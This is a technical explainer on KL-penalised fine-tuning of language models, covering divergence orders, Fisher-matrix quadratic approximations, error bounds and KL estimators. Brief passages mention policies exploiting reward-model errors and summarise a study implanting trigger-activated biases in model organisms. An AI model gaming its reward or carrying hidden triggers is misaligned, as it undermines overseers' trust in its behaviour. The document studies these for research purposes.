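# KL-constrained fine-tuning and the limits of its quadratic approximation

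## What a KL penalty is meant to do in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already has general abilities, usually to make it follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or refuse harmful requests. Changes that help on the training task can make the model worse at other things. A common safeguard is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Much of the theory about such penalties approximates the divergence with a quadratic function of the change in the model's weights. The approximation is accurate when that change is small, but fine-tuning can easily change the weights too much for it to hold.

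A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of a whole response. In reinforcement learning, the model viewed as a probability distribution is called the policy. The reference model is the policy that trainers measure drift from, usually the checkpoint where fine-tuning began. A reward is a number that scores a response.

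Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of responses that people or another model wrote beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that, for example, checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on code.

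### The divergence and the order of its arguments

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens or responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is the average of log P − log Q over samples from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q changes it.

Suppose a prompt leaves only three plausible next tokens, and compare two fine-tuned policies with the reference.

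| | Monday | Tuesday | Sunday | KL(policy‖reference) | KL(reference‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Policy B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |

For policy A the first value, KL(policy‖reference), is 0.40 log(0.40/0.50) + 0.39 log(0.39/0.49) + 0.21 log(0.21/0.01), or −0.089 − 0.089 + 0.639. The only positive term comes from "Sunday", which the reference almost never produces and the policy produces about a fifth of the time. KL(reference‖policy) weights that token by the reference's probability of 0.01, so the token has little effect on it. Policy B almost never produces "Tuesday", which the reference produces often, and its KL(reference‖policy) is about 2.5 times its KL(policy‖reference).

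The asymmetry is larger if a policy drops "Tuesday" altogether and spreads the lost probability proportionally over the other two tokens. KL(reference‖policy) is then infinite, while KL(policy‖reference) is −log 0.51, about 0.67 nats. A KL(policy‖reference) penalty therefore strongly deters new behaviour to which the reference assigns low probability, but only weakly deters the loss of old behaviour.

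In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert calls KL(policy‖reference) the reverse KL and identifies it as the usual penalty. He also shows that ordinary SFT minimises a divergence in the other order, KL(data‖policy), because the SFT loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the weights. Papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so it is safer to write out the arguments.

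### The objective and its exact optimum

The KL-regularised objective is

maximise E[reward] − β KL(policy‖reference),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The coefficient β is an exchange rate: it fixes how much extra reward must pay for one more nat of drift.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the reward term alone is a poor objective for a language model. The policy that maximizes it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward function would not prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. In practice, this collapse makes the model's text repetitive and less fluent.

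With the penalty in place the best policy has a closed form:

optimal policy(y given x) = reference(y given x) × exp(reward(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and fold the reward into the logarithm. The result is KL(policy‖optimal policy) − log Z(x), and since the second term does not depend on the policy, the minimum lies where the first is zero. No step assumes that the change is small, and the weights do not appear.

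In the three-token example, let "Sunday" earn a reward of 1 and the other two tokens nothing.

| β | Probability of "Sunday" at the optimum | KL(optimum‖reference), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities little here, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 makes a rare token the most likely one. "Monday" and "Tuesday" have the same reward, and their ratio stays at 50 to 49 in every row of the table, so the ideal penalised policy preserves the relative probabilities of tokens that the reward does not distinguish. Doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as halving β, so comparing coefficients between projects can be misleading if their rewards are scaled differently.

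A real training run may not reach this optimum. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the network may be unable to represent the target distribution, and training only searches for the nearest distribution that the network can represent. The closed form describes the distribution that maximizes the objective, but does not guarantee what a finite number of gradient steps will preserve.

### The leash and the step limit

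Most reinforcement-learning runs have a second limit, which doesn't involve the reference model. In each round of training, the current policy writes a batch of responses, the trainer scores them, and one or more gradient steps use the scores. Those scores describe the policy that wrote the responses, so they become unreliable once the new policy has moved far from it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a band around 1, so that moving the ratio further outside the band doesn't improve the objective. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later variant, keeps the clipping and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

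*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes both limits for GRPO. The first is a penalty, weighted by β, on divergence from the reference policy, which has the model's initial parameters. The second is a clip, set by a separate number ε, relative to the old policy, which has the parameters from just before the current update. The first limit is always measured from the start of training, but the second moves with the policy, so a thousand updates can each stay within it and still take the policy far from where it began.

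Similar notation and terms can obscure whether a method limits drift from the initial model or the size of each update. In the small-scale experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO has a KL penalty with β = 0.04, but it penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch, because those models train from scratch and have no reference. The penalty therefore limits the size of each update. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust region" around the initial model, though in the older literature a trust region surrounds the current policy and limits a single update. In the report on the open-weight model GLM-5, β = 2 is a cutoff for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training software and the text-generation software, not the strength of a KL penalty.

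### From KL control to β = 0

The KL penalty predates large chatbots. Korbak and colleagues trace it to work by Natasha Jaques and co-authors, who called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and KL-control in 2019. When Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models in 2019, they varied the penalty coefficient β during training. Lambert describes their method in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course. They chose a target KL, and a controller adjusted β after each update. It took the relative gap between measured and target KL, clipped it to ±0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result, so β could change by at most 2% at a time. Runs with different random seeds then finished with the same KL budget, which made them comparable.

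Practitioners later switched to a small constant KL coefficient. Lambert notes that open-instruct, a public training codebase, now uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05, and that the maintainers of the widely used TRL library have deleted its adaptive controller. The DeepSeekMath team, who first used GRPO, also measured the KL from a reference model such as the SFT checkpoint.

By 2026, practice had split. Lambert still describes the penalty in his textbook as part of most RLHF implementations, but he reports in his lecture that it is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools over many turns. These statements are compatible because one of the main reasons for the penalty is weaker in RLVR. A reward model is a learned proxy, and a policy that drifts far enough will find responses that exploit its errors. RLVR instead uses a program to check answers, which is much harder to exploit.

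Several recent recipes keep it:

- *ReviewGuard* (2026), on a model that assists with peer review, has a frozen reference and a coefficient of 0.1, with over-optimisation as the stated worry.
- *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) has both the clip and a penalty towards the starting weights.
- DeepSeek retained a KL term in the training behind *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and replaced its estimator with an unbiased one.

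Others keep it at a nominal strength. For the language-model runs on grade-school mathematics in *Target Policy Optimization*, the coefficient is 0.001.

A third group has dropped the KL penalty, for various reasons. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement, but kept the clip on each update. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped it because the policy and reference together did not fit in the memory of two H100 processors. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the KL term in its GRPO objective, but its table of settings gives β as 0.0, which turns the term off. Lambert adds Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, whose recipes have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. These are all open recipes, and the developers of the leading closed models seldom publish a β.

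A run without a KL penalty may still use a KL divergence in another role. GLM-5's developers found that successive training stages eroded skills from earlier ones, and their final stage distils the earlier checkpoints into the policy, using text that the policy itself generates. For its V4 series, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with SFT and GRPO, then merged them into one model by the same kind of distillation. The objective in this distillation is to minimise the divergence from another model, with no opposing reward.

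Evidence on whether a KL penalty helps is mixed. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with PPO on dialogue and on programming problems. With a fixed-reference penalty, the KL and the reward both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose for a while, then fell abruptly as the KL rose sharply. A penalty is meant to prevent this kind of collapse, but the result rests on one small model, and the paper advocates a replacement for both options. Lambert, by contrast, shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL rose and then fluctuated, with no collapse. In his group's TMax recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the group settled on no penalty.

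A KL penalty can also be meant to preserve a model's existing abilities, but the evidence that an explicit penalty does this is thinner. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies models that researchers deliberately give an unwanted behaviour, here biases that a trigger switches on. Adding KL(policy‖reference) to SFT with a coefficient of 0.1 changed scores for retained domain knowledge by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 on the three biases, all within noise. The penalty did seem to help the new behaviour take hold. Age bias took hold in 3 of 12 configurations with the penalty and 1 of 12 without it, and race bias in 3 of 6 and 1 of 6, while gender bias was a tie. This result is tentative because the counts are so small.

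### Where the quadratic form enters

Typical code for the recipes above samples responses from the policy and estimates the divergence from each sampled token's log-probabilities under both models. None of the recipes computes a quadratic form to apply its penalty. The estimate's errors come from sampling and do not depend on how far the weights have moved.

The quadratic approximation is KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sharply the divergence curves around the starting weights.

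- Step-size rules. Natural-gradient methods and trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor from 2015, use F to choose a direction and a length for an update that should cost a set amount of KL.
- Penalties on the weights themselves. Elastic weight consolidation, a method against forgetting, charges for the squared change in each weight in proportion to its entry on the diagonal of F. The trainer never has to run the old model again, but the charge is only as good as the approximation.
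- Theory. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Yuntao Bai and co-authors that reward in RLHF grows roughly in line with the square root of KL(policy‖reference). A reward linear in the weight change and a quadratic KL would produce that pattern, though other mechanisms might as well. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) leans on a related idea. In its runs with 8-billion-parameter models, enforcing different divergences led to a similar trade-off between reward and KL, and the authors conjecture that at low KL the two argument orders nearly coincide. They expect that to break down in long runs. It has already broken down for policy A above, with 0.46 nats in one order and 0.19 in the other.
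- Arguments from a small KL to a small change in the model. Someone measures a low divergence on the training prompts, infers that the weights have barely moved in any direction that matters, and concludes that behaviour on other prompts is safe too.

The last of these matters most to anyone who has to approve a fine-tuned model, and it has some empirical support. Lambert reports a result by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL on the new task's prompts predicted how much the model forgot of its old tasks, with an R² of 0.96 across several kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning. But they measured KL(reference‖policy), while the usual penalty limits KL(policy‖reference), which can be as low as 0.67 nats even when the policy has stopped producing "Tuesday" entirely.

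## The quadratic approximation and where it fails

The quadratic approximation is a Taylor expansion of the KL divergence around the starting weights. It matches the divergence's value, slope and curvature there. The higher-order terms it drops determine how large the error is and whether the approximation is too high or too low.

Let θ be the weights of the old policy and θ + Δθ the weights of the new one. If the old policy is the reference model, KL(new‖old) is the usual penalty, KL(policy‖reference), and KL(old‖new) is KL(reference‖policy).

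### From the divergence to the Fisher matrix

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, derive the approximation for KL(old‖new). They move from the old weights to the new ones in a straight line and follow the divergence along the way:

φ(τ) = KL(old ‖ policy at θ + τΔθ), with τ running from 0 to 1.

The value φ(0) is zero, because it compares the old policy with itself.

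The slope φ′(0) is the average of −∇log p · Δθ over samples from the old policy. Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the average of ∇log p over samples from p is also zero, and so is the slope. This is consistent with the divergence having a minimum where the policies agree, since it is zero there and never negative.

The curvature φ″(0) is −Δθᵀ(average of ∇²log p)Δθ. Differentiating the sum of the probabilities a second time gives

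Σ p (∇²log p + ∇log p ∇log pᵀ) = 0,

so minus the average second derivative equals the average outer product of the gradients, which is the Fisher matrix F. Taylor's formula multiplies the curvature by ½, which gives KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

The same formula has an exact remainder, ∫₀¹ (1−τ)[φ″(τ) − φ″(0)] dτ. It adds up how much the curvature changes along the path, and gives more weight to changes near the start. Melo and colleagues use F at each intermediate point as the curvature there, so their version reads

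KL(old‖new) = ½ ΔθᵀF(θ)Δθ + ∫₀¹ (1−τ) Δθᵀ[F(θ+τΔθ) − F(θ)]Δθ dτ.

If F changes by at most L per unit of distance in weight space, this integral is at most L‖Δθ‖³/6. Halving the weight change then divides the quadratic term by four and the error bound by eight. They drop the cubic term, which they describe as often negligible in practice.

Their version of the remainder is exact only if the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, are linear functions of the weights. F at an intermediate point averages over samples from the policy at that point, whereas KL(old‖new) always averages over samples from the old policy. The two averages give the same curvature at τ = 0, but without linear logits they don't agree along the whole path. In a neural network, the formula therefore leaves out a term. That term is also cubic for small changes, so the error has the stated order, but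 L‖Δθ‖³/6 does not bound all of it.

The derivation also holds fixed the contexts (prompts and partly written responses) over which it averages. This introduces no error for KL(old‖new), because the divergence between whole responses is the expected sum of the token-level divergences along text that the old policy generates. KL(new‖old) averages over text from the new policy, which shifts as the weights change. Ignoring this shift adds a third-order error, because the shift is proportional to the weight change and multiplies token-level divergences that are already quadratic.

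### Why both argument orders start out the same

KL belongs to the family of f-divergences. Each f-divergence is the average of f(u) over samples from the old policy, where u = new probability / old probability and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives KL(old‖new), f(u) = u log u gives KL(new‖old), and f(u) = (u−1)² gives the χ² divergence, Σ (new − old)²/old.

We can write the ratio of probabilities as 1 + ε and expand f around 1. The linear term is f′(1) times the average of ε, which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The next term is ½f″(1) times the average of ε², and that average is χ². Both KL orders have f″(1) = 1, so both are about ½χ² when the change is small. In that case ε is about ∇log p·Δθ, so ½χ² is about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

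*On f-Divergences* (2018) explains that the two argument orders agree because swapping the arguments replaces f with a different function that has the same second derivative at 1. *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) gives the general result that every f-divergence scaled to f″(1) = 1 reduces to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. For Rényi divergences, a related family with an order α, the coefficient is α/2 instead of ½. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credited the Rényi result to earlier work but could not point to a reference that gave the exact technical conditions. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) proves the result under stated regularity conditions.

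KL(policy‖reference) and KL(reference‖policy) have the same quadratic approximation, so an argument that uses only that approximation cannot help in choosing between them. In practice, the first mainly deters new behaviour and the second mainly deters the loss of old behaviour, and this difference lies entirely in the higher-order terms. *Asymptotic expansion of the risk of maximum likelihood estimator* (2015) shows that across the α-divergences, a one-parameter family that contains both KL orders, the second-order term is always the Fisher matrix, while the third-order term depends on α, so the two orders first differ in the third-order term.

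Adding more terms does not always improve the approximation. *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) extends the expansion to higher powers of ε, provided the remainder stays bounded. This condition is strict for the logarithm, because its series around 1 diverges once the probability ratio exceeds 2. If fine-tuning more than doubles the probability of even one token, adding terms eventually makes the estimate worse.

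### Splitting the error between the softmax and the network

The weights affect the probabilities in two stages: the network turns weights into logits, and the softmax turns logits into probabilities. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. The log-probability of a token is its own logit minus log Σ exp(logits), and its gradient with respect to the logits is e − p, where e has a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule multiplies this by Jᵀ. Averaging the outer products gives

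F = average over contexts of Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J.

The matrix in the middle is the covariance matrix of the token sampled from the policy. For one context, ΔθᵀFΔθ is therefore the variance, under the old policy, of the logit changes JΔθ that a linear model of the network predicts. The quadratic approximation to the KL is half of that variance, so adding the same constant to every logit adds nothing to it.

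Melo and colleagues apply the formula only to the last layer, where the logits are a weight matrix times a vector h of features. With the features held fixed, J depends only on h, and F becomes the average of (diag p − ppᵀ) ⊗ hhᵀ, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. *FIRAL* (2024), a paper on choosing training examples for multi-class logistic regression, uses the same expression with the input in place of h.

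The factorisation separates two ways for the approximation to fail:

- Softmax error arises because diag p − ppᵀ changes as the probabilities change.
- Jacobian error arises because J changes as the weights change.

A model with exactly linear logits has no Jacobian error, but it still has softmax error.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a context allows only two tokens. One of them has probability p, and fine-tuning raises its logit by s while leaving the other logit alone. This multiplies the token's odds by eˢ. With q for its new probability, the formulas are

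- quadratic value = ½ p(1−p)s²
- KL(old‖new) = log(1 − p + peˢ) − ps
- KL(new‖old) = qs − log(1 − p + peˢ).

| Old probability | Logit change | New probability | Quadratic value | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | +4 | 0.052 | 0.0080 | 0.048 | 0.155 |
| 0.001 | +7 | 0.52 | 0.0245 | 0.73 | 2.92 |
| 0.001 | −4 | 0.00002 | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.0009 |
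| 0.5 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | +4 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

For the rare token, after a rise of 4, the quadratic value is too low by a factor of 6 for KL(old‖new) and 19 for KL(new‖old). After a rise of 7, the factors are 30 and 119. For the token that starts at 0.5, the quadratic value is too high for both divergences.

The reason lies in how the curvature changes between the old policy and the new one. With linear logits, both divergences are weighted integrals of the same quantity. Let c(τ) be the variance of the logit changes under the policy at point τ. Then

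KL(old‖new) = ∫₀¹ (1−τ) c(τ) dτ and KL(new‖old) = ∫₀¹ τ c(τ) dτ.

The quadratic approximation holds c at its starting value, which makes both integrals equal to half that value. In the two-token case, c is s² times q(1−q), where q is the token's current probability along the path. For the rare token, q(1−q) starts at 0.001, the value the approximation uses throughout, but it reaches 0.049 after a rise of 4 and peaks at 0.25 when q is one half. KL(new‖old) gives more weight to the end of the path, where the curvature is higher, so the approximation underestimates it more.

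For the token that starts at 0.5, the curvature is at its peak and can only fall. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2009) gives the derivative of the curvature as q(1−q)(1−2q), which changes sign at one half. The quadratic value is too low when a token's probability moves towards one half and too high when it moves away. The rows with changes of −4 and +4 therefore have errors of opposite sign, although their quadratic values are the same.

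A token's probability can also rise past one half towards 1, and for a large enough logit change s the quadratic value is too high. It grows with s², whereas KL(new‖old) can never exceed −log p and KL(old‖new) eventually grows only in proportion to s. But for a token that starts at 0.001, the quadratic value would overtake KL(new‖old) only after a logit change of about 118, so in practice the estimate for a rare token that training promotes is always too low.

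### Rare tokens and larger vocabularies

The three-token policies from the introduction show both errors. Policy A raised the probability of "Sunday" from 0.01 to 0.21, and policy B moved nearly all the probability of "Tuesday" to "Monday".

| | Quadratic value | KL(reference‖policy) | KL(policy‖reference) | Variance of log-ratios under the reference | Variance under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
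| Policy A | 0.053 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 1.77 |
| Policy B | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 5.18 | 0.21 |

The last two columns give the curvature at the two ends of the path. A log-ratio is a token's logit change minus the same constant for every token, so the log-ratios have the same variance as the logit changes. Comparing the variances is a quick but not certain way to predict the direction of the softmax error, because the curvature can rise and fall between the two ends. For policy A, the curvature is 17 times higher at the end of the path than at the start, and the quadratic value is too low. For policy B, the curvature falls by a factor of 25, and the quadratic value is too high.

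The quadratic approximation fails most on rare tokens because F weights each token by its old probability. Suppose a token's probability rises from one in a million to one half. The quadratic value is about 0.0001, while KL(old‖new) is 0.69 and KL(new‖old) is 6.2. Making an even rarer token this common gives a smaller quadratic value and a larger KL(new‖old). A language model's vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them rare in any given context, so many large changes to the model's output have a small quadratic value when F is computed at the old weights.

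Shortcuts in computing F can make this worse. To save memory, Melo and colleagues rely on the sampler keeping fewer than 100 candidate tokens at each step and giving the rest zero probability. A token outside that set adds nothing to such a curvature estimate, even if the update will raise its probability.

The divergences first differ in their third-order terms. Let m be the average cubed deviation of the logit changes from their mean, under the old policy. With linear logits, the third-order term is m/6 for KL(old‖new), m/3 for KL(new‖old) and m/2 for ½χ². Promoting a rare token makes m positive, so all three exceed the quadratic value, KL(old‖new) by the least and ½χ² by the most. For the logit rise of 7, the quadratic value is 0.0245, while KL(old‖new) is 0.73, KL(new‖old) is 2.92 and ½χ² is about 137.

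The two-token arithmetic also applies to whole responses. At the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, a response's log-ratio is its reward divided by β, minus a constant. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, "correct" and "wrong" behave like the two tokens, with a logit change of 1/β. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, the row with +7 describes the optimum at β = 1/7, or about 0.14. Several recipes in the introduction use a β of 0.1 or less. Their runs may not reach the optimum, but that optimum can be far outside the range where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

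### A bound on the softmax error

Convex optimisation supplies a limit on the softmax error. Let S be the spread of the logit changes in a context, the largest minus the smallest. The derivative of the curvature along the path is the average cubed deviation of the logit changes from their mean. No deviation can exceed S, so this derivative is at most S times the variance, which is S times the curvature itself. A quantity that grows or shrinks at a relative rate of at most S stays within these limits:

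c(0)e^(−Sτ) ≤ c(τ) ≤ c(0)e^(Sτ).

Putting them into the integral for KL(old‖new) gives

2(e^(−S) + S − 1)/S² ≤ KL(old‖new) / quadratic value ≤ 2(e^S − S − 1)/S².

Bach proved this kind of bound for logistic regression with two outcomes. *FIRAL* extends it to many classes but replaces S with twice the largest absolute logit change, which is never smaller than S, so its bound is somewhat looser. The argument works because the second derivative bounds the third. Doikov (2023) calls this property quasi-self-concordance in *Minimizing Quasi-Self-Concordant Functions by Gradient Regularization of Newton Method*. His examples include log Σ exp(logits), the source of all the softmax curvature.

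The limits on c(τ) also bound KL(new‖old), with a lower factor of 2(1 − (1+S)e^(−S))/S² and an upper factor of 2((S−1)e^S + 1)/S².

| Spread S | KL(old‖new) / quadratic value | KL(new‖old) / quadratic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 to 1.07 | 0.88 to 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.74 to 1.44 | 0.53 to 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.38 to 6.2 | 0.11 to 20.6 |
| 7 | 0.24 to 44 | 0.04 to 269 |

The ratios for a rare token are close to the upper limits. For the token that starts at probability 0.001, a rise of 1 gives ratios of 1.44 and 2.00, and a rise of 4 gives 6.0 and 19.4. At a rise of 7, the ratios are further below the limits because the curvature stops growing as the token's probability nears one half.

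The full next-token distributions of both models are enough to calculate S, because the log-ratios have the same spread as the logit changes. If every token's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, a common clipping range in PPO, S would be at most 0.41 and KL(old‖new) would be between 0.88 and 1.15 times the softmax part of the estimate. Clipping does not guarantee that the ratios stay in this range, but these figures make it plausible that the cubic term is small for one cautious update.

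For an average over many contexts, the safe choice is the largest spread in any context. This can be very pessimistic, because a token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion adds about 7 to the spread and almost nothing to the divergence. At larger spreads the bound gives little information. For example, the optimum with 0/1 rewards and β = 0.1 has S = 10, and the bound allows KL(new‖old) to be anything from a fiftieth of the quadratic value to about 4,000 times it.

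### When the Jacobian changes too

The bound assumes that JΔθ gives the true logit changes. But the layers of a neural network multiply one another, so changing one layer alters the effect of changing the next. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, is a simple case of this. It adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and one of the two usually starts at zero.

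In the simplest case, those matrices are single numbers a and b, and their product is the logit of one of two tokens. At the start, a = 1 and b = 0, and both tokens have probability one half. Training moves a to 2 and b to 1, which raises the logit by 2. The Jacobian at the start is 0 for a and 1 for b, so a linear approximation using it gives a rise of only 1.

| Calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, with F at the starting weights | 0.125 |
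| Half the variance of the true logit changes | 0.500 |
| KL(old‖new) | 0.434 |

The step from 0.125 to 0.500 is Jacobian error, and the step from 0.500 to 0.434 is softmax error. The two errors have opposite signs here and partly offset each other, but they may not in other cases.

The same toy model gives a size for the term missing from the remainder that Melo and colleagues derived. Their formula, with F recomputed at every point along the path, gives 0.317 instead of 0.434. The missing term is

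∫₀¹ (1−τ) Σ [p at τ − p at 0] Δθᵀ(∇² of the logit)Δθ dτ,

where the sum runs over tokens. It is zero if the logits are linear, and in this example it accounts for the remaining 0.117.

The middle row of the table is also useful on a real model, because it needs only the log-ratios, not J. If all three quantities use the same contexts, comparing the middle row with ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ isolates the Jacobian error, and comparing it with the measured KL isolates the softmax error. The Jacobian error has no universal limit as the softmax error does. Its size depends on the network and the training, and whether J stays nearly constant in practice has to be tested experimentally.

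### A small KL does not guarantee a good approximation

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the quadratic form to the divergence on safety data. They say that limiting KL(old‖new) keeps fine-tuning in a neighbourhood where the geometry is locally quadratic. This is true of a small enough change in a given direction, but no single KL threshold is small enough for all directions. Suppose that promoting a rare token produces a KL(old‖new) of exactly 0.01 nats. The quadratic value is too low by a factor of 2.9 if the token's initial probability was 0.001, and by a factor of 9.2 if it was 0.0001.

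The average KL over contexts can be small even when the quadratic approximation is inaccurate. If one position in a thousand changes as in the row with +7 and the rest do not change, the average KL(old‖new) is 0.0007 nats, but the quadratic value is still 30 times too low.

Methods that hold F fixed over several updates also assume that F changes little during those updates. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses the quadratic form to work out when training stays stable if the reference model slowly follows the policy. Its solution for a run of k steps assumes that the gradient and F change extremely slowly during those steps. In the two-token example, however, the softmax part of F grows 49-fold as the token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.052, while KL(old‖new) stays below 0.05 nats. With more tokens and a changing J, F can also rotate, so that directions with little curvature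 at the start gain more later.

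## Measuring the divergence during training

Training code can estimate the KL without F, using the log-ratios of tokens that the policy samples. Computing the exact value for whole responses is infeasible because the sum would run over every possible response.

### Three estimators

Let ℓ be the log-ratio of a sampled token, log(policy probability / reference probability), and let w = e^(−ℓ) be the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Three functions of ℓ are in common use:

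- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ½ℓ²
- k3 = w − 1 + ℓ.

k1 comes straight from the definition, so its average is unbiased. It is negative for any token that the policy makes less likely than the reference does, and its average over a small batch can be negative too, although the true divergence cannot. When the two models are close, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, and the noise is much larger than the quantity of interest.

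k2 is never negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called it a good though biased estimator and explained how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low. k3 does this by adding w − 1 to k1. Over samples from the policy, the average of w is Σ policy × (reference/policy) = 1, so the extra term averages zero and the mean stays correct. For small changes it also cancels most of k1's noise. k3 is never negative, because log w never exceeds w − 1.

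The table compares the three estimators in two cases from the two-token example and a third where the policy almost stops producing "Tuesday". The standard deviations are for a single sample. The means of k1 and k3 equal the true KL.

| Change | True KL(policy‖reference) | Mean of k2 | SD of k1 | SD of k2 | SD of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token at 0.5, logit +0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0995 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
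| Token at 0.001, logit +7 | 2.92 | 10.4 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| "Tuesday" from 0.49 to 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 48.9 |

In the first row, k1's standard deviation is 20 times the true value. A standard error of 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 independent samples with k1 and two with k3.

k2 is a second quadratic approximation, in the log-ratio instead of the weights. The two approximations agree for small changes and can err in opposite directions for large ones. After the logit rise of 7, the weight-space form gave 0.0245, far below the true 2.92. k2 weights the promoted token by its new probability of 0.52, not its old one, and squares a log-ratio of 6.3, so its mean is 10.4.

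k2 is not always too high. It exceeds k3 on every token whose probability rose and falls short of k3 on every token whose probability fell. Since k3 is unbiased, the average of these differences is k2's bias. Promoting a rare token makes k2 too high, and nearly eliminating a common one makes it too low, as in the last row.

### Where k3 becomes unreliable

The last row is also a bad case for k3. When the policy produces "Tuesday", w is 4,900 and k3 is about 4,890. A batch of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no "Tuesday", and k3 then averages 0.18 instead of 0.67. If the token appears once, the average is about 5.1. k1 averages between 0.66 and 0.68 in either case.

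Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, show the same problem with two normal distributions. They drew 10,000 samples from one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, and estimated its KL from the standard normal, whose true value is 1.134. Over four repetitions, k1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135. k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, with a sample standard deviation that ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. The true variance of k3 is infinite in this example. A softmax over a finite vocabulary keeps the variance finite, but as the table shows, it can still be too large for any practical batch.

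k3 also loses its unbiasedness if the policy gives zero probability to something the reference can produce. In the introduction's case where "Tuesday" disappears entirely, w is 0.51 for every sample and k3 is always 0.18, with no noise to hint at the error.

A common way to cause a similar error is to sample with a temperature below 1, or from only the most probable tokens, and then score the text under the unmodified policy. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that the tokens must be actual samples from the distribution whose log-probabilities the code uses. On other text, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither KL.

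### A correct value can have the wrong gradient

Training requires the gradient of the penalty. Changing the weights alters both the estimate for each sampled token and how often the policy produces that token. Automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect, because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed.

For a single token, differentiating Σ policy × ℓ gives Σ ∇policy × (ℓ + 1). The "+1" contributes nothing because the probabilities always sum to one. The correct gradient is therefore the average of ℓ∇log policy over samples from the policy.

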